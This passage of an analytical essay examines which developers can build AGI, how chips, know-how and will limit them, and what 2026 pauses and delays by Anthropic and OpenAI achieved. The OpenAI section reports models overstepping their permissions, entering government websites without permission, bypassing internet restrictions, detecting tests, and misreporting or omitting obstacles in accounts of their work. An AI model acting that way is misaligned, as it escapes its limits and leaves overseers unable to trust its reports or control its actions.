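The surveys also missed much of the relevant know-how, because a group could discover methods that others would use to pursue AGI without aiming at it itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep learning groups unless they named AGI as their aim, because there were too many to review individually. They excluded Google Brain as insufficiently focused on AGI, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer. They found no AGI project at Alibaba, whose chief executive declared AGI the company's main goal in 2025. They did warn that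 the picture would look very different if AGI came from deep learning.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an index covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the ranking on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's model.

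| Developer | Best public model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |

The order changes often. In the October results, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind the leader, but by early November Google had a model at the top. OpenAI leads on a test of scientific research tasks, even though Anthropic leads overall. These are public models, and developers may have stronger ones in house.

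All three companies began with a stated aim and people who knew the methods, but got compute in different ways. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general intelligence, and gained access to Google's money and data centres when Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI announced its aim in 2015 and recruited Sutskever from Google Brain, but it depended on donors until it turned to Microsoft.

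Anthropic is the clearest case of people taking their know-how to a new company. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, who had run OpenAI's scaling-laws team, left with several colleagues in December 2020 after disagreements over how AI should be built. They launched Anthropic four weeks later. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the scaling-laws paper, and Tom Brown, who had led the training of GPT-3, according to Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*.

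Some of that knowledge had already moved between companies. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and on neural networks at Google Brain. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* adds that Chris Olah had spent three years at Google Brain and that Brown had worked at Google DeepMind between two periods at OpenAI.

In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's Claude as very similar to OpenAI's GPT models, and found this hardly surprising because Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. The founders knew what the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 had left out, such as how to keep a large training run from failing and which ideas OpenAI had tried without success.

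They also had conviction, because they had watched the loss fall as predicted. This makes it hard to say how much of Anthropic's success came from skill and how much from readiness to act on results that richer companies had also seen. But a new company with only conviction would have had to learn those skills from the beginning.

Anthropic at first lacked money for chips, but investors supplied it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put tens of millions of dollars into the first funding round, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million through his company FTX. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, became two of the largest backers. In May 2026 Anthropic raised another $65 billion. In 2010 Goertzel had been unable to raise $5 million a year with only a design to show investors, whereas Anthropic's founders could point to GPT-3.

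The split also added to the number of able developers, since a disagreement about caution inside one had produced two.

### xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with money, a declared wish to build AGI and eleven co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented the training method Adam. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, then doubled the number. Bloomberg reported in mid-2025 that the company was spending about $1 billion a month. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it the following month. By then about half the founding team had left.

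This paid for rapid progress. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, which xAI released in the summer of 2026, came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google's. It scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 and cost far less to run than its closest rivals. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of tasks for AI agents, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

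xAI did not keep that position. No Grok model was in the top six of the October index, though the tests had changed by then. On 10 November, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports, a user asked Musk how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5. Musk answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He expected Grok 5 to pass it within two or three months.

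Musk was comparing Grok 4.8, which was still in training, with a finished model. But Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 seven weeks before his remark, and the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before it. If Grok 5 had passed Opus 5.5 on Musk's schedule, xAI would have been roughly four or five months behind.

Musk's account of his engineers' work is better evidence of why xAI trailed the leaders. They had spent considerable time cleaning the examples used to teach Grok to follow instructions, and they had rewritten the software that trains and runs the model. Both tasks mostly require skill and labour. xAI also had plenty of chips and determination, so it most likely lacked know-how. But its late start could also explain the gap, because the leaders had been accumulating experience for years before xAI existed. Three years of heavy spending had still brought the new company to within months of the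 leaders.

### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, had employed well-known AI researchers since 2013, owned an enormous number of chips and published its own family of language models, Llama. But Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and that summer Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI work around a new laboratory devoted to superintelligence.

Meta paid $14.3 billion in a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Newsmax's *Meta Unveils Superintelligence's 1st AI Model* (2026) reports that Meta also offered some engineers pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars. HuffPost Greece's *Meta και Ζούκερμπεργκ παρουσιάζουν το Muse Spark* says the company hired more than 50 researchers from rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta then froze hiring and divided the new organisation into four smaller units. Zuckerberg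 argued that small teams that understand a whole project make discoveries more easily than large organisations.

By MCC's tests, a high price is a sign that an input is scarce. Nobody offers an engineer hundreds of millions of dollars for knowledge available in a published paper. Meta spent even more on equipment, $72 billion in 2025, and *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026) puts its planned capital spending at $145 billion. But total spending doesn't show which input limited progress. A company can spend most of its money on chips and still gain more from hiring one more expert than from spending the same amount on more chips.

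Meta's rebuilt laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as a step towards "personal superintelligence". In September Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026). In October it released the larger Muse Wonder, which it trained in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

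Independent results were less favorable. Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, scored highest on only one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's October index, which measured work with documents. Its overall score can't have been above 50, compared with 58 for the leader, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top six places.

Meta therefore seems to have lacked know-how in 2025 and to have bought much of it in little more than a year. Its earlier failure is harder to explain because LeCun, its chief scientist at the time, doubted the promise of language models, so what looks like a lack of skill may partly have been a lack of conviction. Zuckerberg also changed the company's leadership, aims, staff and budget at about the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one change.

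Hiring can bring in only know-how that somebody already has. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, Meta's money is much less useful, except to fund the search for that idea.

### Microsoft

Microsoft had data centres, money and access to OpenAI's technology, but a contract prevented it from pursuing AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said in 2025 that the restriction was to last until 2030 and also limited how much compute Microsoft could use to train a model.

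Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, a compute limit would still apply, but it was well above the compute used for the leading models of the time. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI and rights to its models until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

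Nine days later Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence. He had co-founded DeepMind, so Microsoft already had at least one leader with long experience of such work. But just before the restriction ended, Microsoft had trained its own language model on only about 15,000 chips, while xAI had a cluster of 200,000.

This should be a useful test, because Microsoft's permission changed on a known date while its wealth stayed the same. If the contract was the main obstacle, Microsoft's models should have improved quickly afterwards. A year later, none of them led any of the nine tests in the October index. That month Microsoft also announced a new AI chip, the Maia 300, intended mainly for running models rather than training them.

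It is too early to conclude that Microsoft lacks know-how. Meta needed about 15 months from its hiring campaign to Muse Wonder, and Microsoft had had only 12. Microsoft also had less reason to hurry, since it could sell OpenAI's models and would profit from OpenAI's success. I suspect this lack of urgency mattered more than the contract. Microsoft accepted the restriction because it was content for another company to do the work.

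### Chinese developers and the shortage of chips

None of China's strongest models today comes from the five Chinese projects in the 2020 survey. In the October index, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot, with 46 points. The best Chinese models with publicly downloadable weights, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32. The leading American model scored 58.

On the previous version of the index, the leader was only three points ahead of the best open model, counting Kimi as open because Moonshot planned to release its weights. The gap rose to 12 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, so the rise does not show that Chinese developers suddenly fell behind. The new index relies more on private questions, which a developer cannot train for. Kimi scored 67 per cent on one test of computer tasks, the best result of any model, but only 37 per cent on a broad test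 of knowledge and reasoning, where the leader scored 68. Larger training runs usually help a model retain more facts, so a shortage of compute could explain weak results on knowledge, but so could poorer training data.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022.

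Liang also admitted to a gap in know-how, even though a founder would rather blame a foreign government than his own methods. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training techniques, and twice as much again because their models learned less from their data. A factor of four is about a year and a half of progress at the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated.

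Liang added that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate, did not know how to organise talented people for it, and had become used to making money from other countries' inventions. In one interview, then, he named all three possible shortages, of chips, know-how and will, although he thought only the chips were outside his control.

DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get round the shortage. Their V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the calculations needed by a factor of about 18. They trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with the American rules, and wrote their own low-level code so that the chips could calculate while waiting for data from one another.

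The final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research. This was close to the cost of GPT-3's compute, but it paid for about ten times as many calculations. By MCC's test, such efforts suggest compute was scarce. They also show that a chip shortage can lead engineers to acquire know-how they might otherwise have done without.

Chinese companies had also been getting round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If that forecast is right, computing power is Moonshot's binding constraint, but the forecast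 comes from people with an interest in having the rule relaxed.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of making up for weaker methods by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger ones. These answers may include worked solutions, from which the weaker model learns how to approach a problem as well as the result.

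Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters later reported that Chinese officials, in talks with the United States, had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

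The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A rough calculation suggests that distilling from the 16 million exchanges can't replace pretraining. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A company that distils therefore still needs thousands of chips and the skill to use them. But distillation can replace part of the later training, in which a developer would otherwise have to collect good examples or pay for long runs of trial and error.

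A developer may copy another model's answers because it doesn't know how to train its own model to produce them, or because it knows how but can't spare the compute. Outsiders could learn more about which it lacks if the American companies blocked distillation while the supply of chips stayed the same. But Washington has been acting against both distillation and China's chip supply at once, so if Chinese progress slowed, outsiders couldn't tell which measure had caused it.

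### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

The Chinese government may not share Liang's ambition. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no government that appeared to be pursuing AGI aggressively, although two of China's five AGI projects belonged to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Those who think Beijing has since joined the race point to an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, which called for attention to the development of AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing towards AGI.

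The Politburo's phrase is weaker evidence than it looks in translation, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The same statement called for attention to risks. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and sets no date for AGI.

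Beijing's treatment of foreign chips also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. In 2025 its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have, partly to create customers for Chinese chip-makers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken every chip on offer, but one that expected a long contest, or cared more about independence than about AGI, might well have refused them.

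Officially, Beijing calls the American controls an abuse of national security that disrupts world trade. Washington says it needs them to keep China from using advanced AI for military purposes and surveillance. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration also made American dominance in AI an explicit goal. But it has applied the controls inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

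## What happens when able developers hold back

Export controls are meant to keep a rival from becoming able to build AGI. A developer that is already able to build it can also show restraint, which here means choosing to stop, slow down or withhold its work.

Nobody can test a developer's restraint until the developer is able to build the technology. DARPA could not have built AGI in 1985, so a promise not to build it would have required no sacrifice and caused no delay.

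As of December 2026, no developer has publicly shown a method sure to produce AGI, so we can't yet fully test whether know-how or will has held it back. But each of the leading companies knows how to train a stronger model than its last one, and during 2026 two of them delayed doing so or withheld the resulting model from the public.

### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose that the leading developer stops for d months and that the next willing developer is g months behind. If both would otherwise move at the same speed, the pause delays the first AGI by

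min(d, g)

If the leader pauses for 12 months (d = 12) and the follower is three months behind (g = 3), AGI is delayed by three months. The follower catches up after three months, keeps going and builds AGI first. The other nine months of the pause put the leader behind without delaying AGI any further.

More generally, a developer that is g months behind and stops for d months reaches AGI g + d months after the leader's original date. The developer with the smallest total builds AGI first. The table adds a third developer, eight months behind the leader.

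| Who stops for 12 months | Delay to the first AGI | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 3 months | The second developer |
| The leader and the second developer | 8 months | The third developer |
| All three | 12 months | The leader |

Followers don't have to stop for as long as the leader. For the full 12-month delay, the second developer must stop for nine months and the third for four. But every developer less than a year behind has to take part, and a single refusal shortens the delay, as in the unilateralist's curse.

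When the leading AI developer stops, its followers may slow down too, because many of them train on its models' answers, read about its methods and avoid its mistakes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work.

Suppose the leader is T months from AGI when it stops, and that a follower moves at half speed once it has nobody to copy. The follower needs g months to reach the point where the leader stopped, then 2T months to finish. It arrives g + T months after the leader's original date, so the delay becomes

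min(d, g + T)

Suppose the leader stops for 12 months (d = 12) and the follower is three months behind (g = 3). If the follower needs six more months on top of that gap (T = 6), the delay is nine months, instead of the three it would be with T = 0. If T is 12, the follower would finish 15 months after the leader's original finish date, so the leader can stop for a year and still finish first.

The half speed is only an illustration, and the correction is probably larger for Chinese followers than for American ones. OpenAI and Google do enough of their own research that a pause at Anthropic might hardly slow them. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could slow down without losing its lead applies to all the American companies slowing down together.

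A pause can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay AGI, because the developer can use the time to work on safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. A developer with a three-month lead can spend up to three months making its system safer and still finish first. If it spends 12 months, another developer builds the first AGI, and the extra nine months of safety work protect people only if the other developer adopts the results.

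### Three decisions that people call a pause

News reports use "pause" and "delay" for decisions with very different effects.

| Decision | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed training | Work on a stronger model | Sales of existing models and smaller experiments |
| Delayed release | Public use of a finished model | Use inside the company, including research on the next model |
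| Refusal to build | All work towards AGI | Work on narrow AI and on safety |

A delayed release does not necessarily postpone AGI. Google withheld its early chatbots from the public but continued learning how to build them. By 2026, a withheld model could also help its developer's staff with AI research. But withholding a model slows the developers who would have copied it, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it.

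### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

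Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

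The pause covers only part of Anthropic's research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, and Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated what these steps would do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

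| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improved model | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

By the same model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The formula min(d, g) would give a delay of up to six weeks, but it assumes the leader stops all work, whereas Anthropic's researchers are still looking for better methods, which they can use when pretraining begins.

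The 14-day wait does more because it applies again to each new model, and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that they don't add up in full, because staff keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Their figures agree fairly well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

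Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He wrote in an earlier essay, in September, that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided even an extra year or two. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year.

Outsiders have to take the length of Anthropic's delay on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. But Anthropic had also told investors, in its October filing to sell shares, that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month. A false statement in that filing could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something.

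A delay is weak evidence of restraint if the developer loses nothing by it, and it is hard to see what Anthropic lost by this one. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The company had released its strongest public model three weeks earlier. But Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and by that measure the delay could use up a good part of Anthropic's lead.

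Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, it could do great good, and he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI held back both training and releases in 2026. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which reported early signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk category for hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks while staff tightened security and tested the model. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even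 though they had told the company that they couldn't judge whether it was safe.

In the second half of September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. One research model had also bypassed its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for frontier training.

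On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

OpenAI had already built the model when it decided not to release it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to reuse the model's base, the network produced by pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional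 work.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and the delay may not have fixed that problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the models it released next were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than GPT-6.1, since the comparison was only with GPT-6 Astra.

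### The forced withdrawal in June

The US government forced the most abrupt halt of the year. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the department cited national security but did not define its concerns. Anthropic disabled both models altogether.

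On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

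The order matters because a government used existing laws to get a leading developer, Anthropic, to withdraw its best products at once. It is not evidence about Anthropic's willingness, and it did not stop the company from training its next model. But a government that can do this to one company could probably do it to every company in its territory. That would bring American developers close to the case in which everyone stops, though it would not bind Chinese developers.

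### The view that competition makes restraint collapse

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, argues that companies cannot slow down on their own. Every week that one holds back, its rivals may release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Each company may think a general slowdown would make AI safer but still not want to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

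In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

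After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind expressed support for pacing, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Governments have shown less interest. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance.

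The record of 2026 supports a milder version of the collapse argument. Able developers did hold back, but never for long.

| Case | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its top models | Less than 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of a new Astra | 50 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

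All of these are roughly as long as the leads that Amodei describes, or shorter, as one would expect if competition lets developers hold back only for about as long as their lead. Amodei said that Anthropic probably lost a significant chunk of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back. Meanwhile, rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

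Competition can also spread caution. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible, but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. OpenAI did quickly match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though that was much easier to copy than a pause.

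Those who want a longer delay therefore seek an agreement. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The AI Futures Project's plan for such a deal would have both countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and includes ways to detect cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

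### Technologies that people left undeveloped

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that such pessimism ignores history. She wrote that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, frequently without a treaty. Her many examples included human cloning, some vaccine research and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). AI Impacts later studied such cases, calling them "resisted technological temptations".

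Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In an ordinary race, the winner gains at the loser's expense. If the first advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, including its developers, winning is worth nothing, and a selfish developer that understood this would stop even if its rivals did not. The argument depends on what developers believe, so it has little force with someone like Amodei, who thinks his company can build AI safely and worries about who else might get it.

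Human cloning is her best-known example. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so law alone does not explain the restraint. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, China imprisoned him instead of treating his work as a national advantage, which suggests that rivalry between countries does not always override restraint.

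Human cloning is a less clear example of able developers holding back, because those who held back may not have been able to clone a person. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a doctor with a similar failure rate could not offer parents a usable service. Some of the apparent restraint may be a lack of know-how, and restraint helps to preserve that lack because nobody is allowed to practise on people.

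In her vaccine example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, after an early trial raised fears that vaccination could cause rheumatic fever. They gave up decades of trials even though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But most of these deaths are in poor countries, where drug companies expect to earn little, so weak demand probably helped keep the ban in place.

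Many governments could probably afford to cool the planet, as in the example of the twenty nations, but none has tried it on a large scale. Private companies have been quicker to act. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government then said it would ban such experiments. In 2025 another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop cooling technology.

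AI differs from these technologies in ways that matter for restraint.

| | Profit from going first | Rivalry | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, because few parents want it | Weak, because any national advantage would take a generation | Partly: a DNA test can identify a clone, but a clinic is easy to hide |
| Strep vaccine trials | Moderate | Weak | Yes: companies need approval for trials and for sale |
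| Cooling the planet | Small, because nobody can charge everyone who benefits | Weak so far | Yes: instruments would detect a large release |
| AGI | Possibly enormous | Strong among companies and between countries | Partly: large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

Profit is the greatest difference between developing AGI and cloning humans. Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public in a single share sale, but the first person to clone a baby would not make a comparable fortune. AI developers also earn money from each stronger model before anyone reaches AGI, while a would-be cloner has nothing to sell until the baby is born.

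Rivalry is almost as large a difference. Grace's list also includes biological weapons, which states did have military reasons to want. The United States gave them up in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union run an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. When rivalry is strong, restraint seems to need a way to check that others are also holding back.

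AI is easier to inspect than one might expect, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could find a frontier developer's data centre far more easily than a secret laboratory. But they would also have to tell whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an old one, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows how little outsiders can learn about that today.

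Grace's cases show that people sometimes choose not to build things that are valuable and possible. They are weaker evidence that restraint would last with AI, since none of them combines a large private profit with strong rivalry. But they don't rule out lasting restraint, because checking compliance might be easier for AI than it was for biological weapons.

### The call for a ban on superintelligence

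In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of the companies closest to building superintelligence did not. Most signatories could not have built it, so their signatures are evidence of public opinion rather than of restraint.

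The ban is conditional, but its conditions are demanding enough that it could last for many years. Researchers disagree about what would make a superintelligent system safe, and the statement does not specify how to measure consensus or who would decide that it existed. Public support would also have to grow a good deal, since 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

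A ban on superintelligence would leave some room for AGI, which need not be superintelligent. But a developer could run many copies of an AGI at high speed and set them to work on better AI, so a ban that allowed AGI would have to control how owners used it.

The companies' own proposals are far less restrictive than a ban. On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The 2025 statement would prohibit building one until both of its conditions were met.
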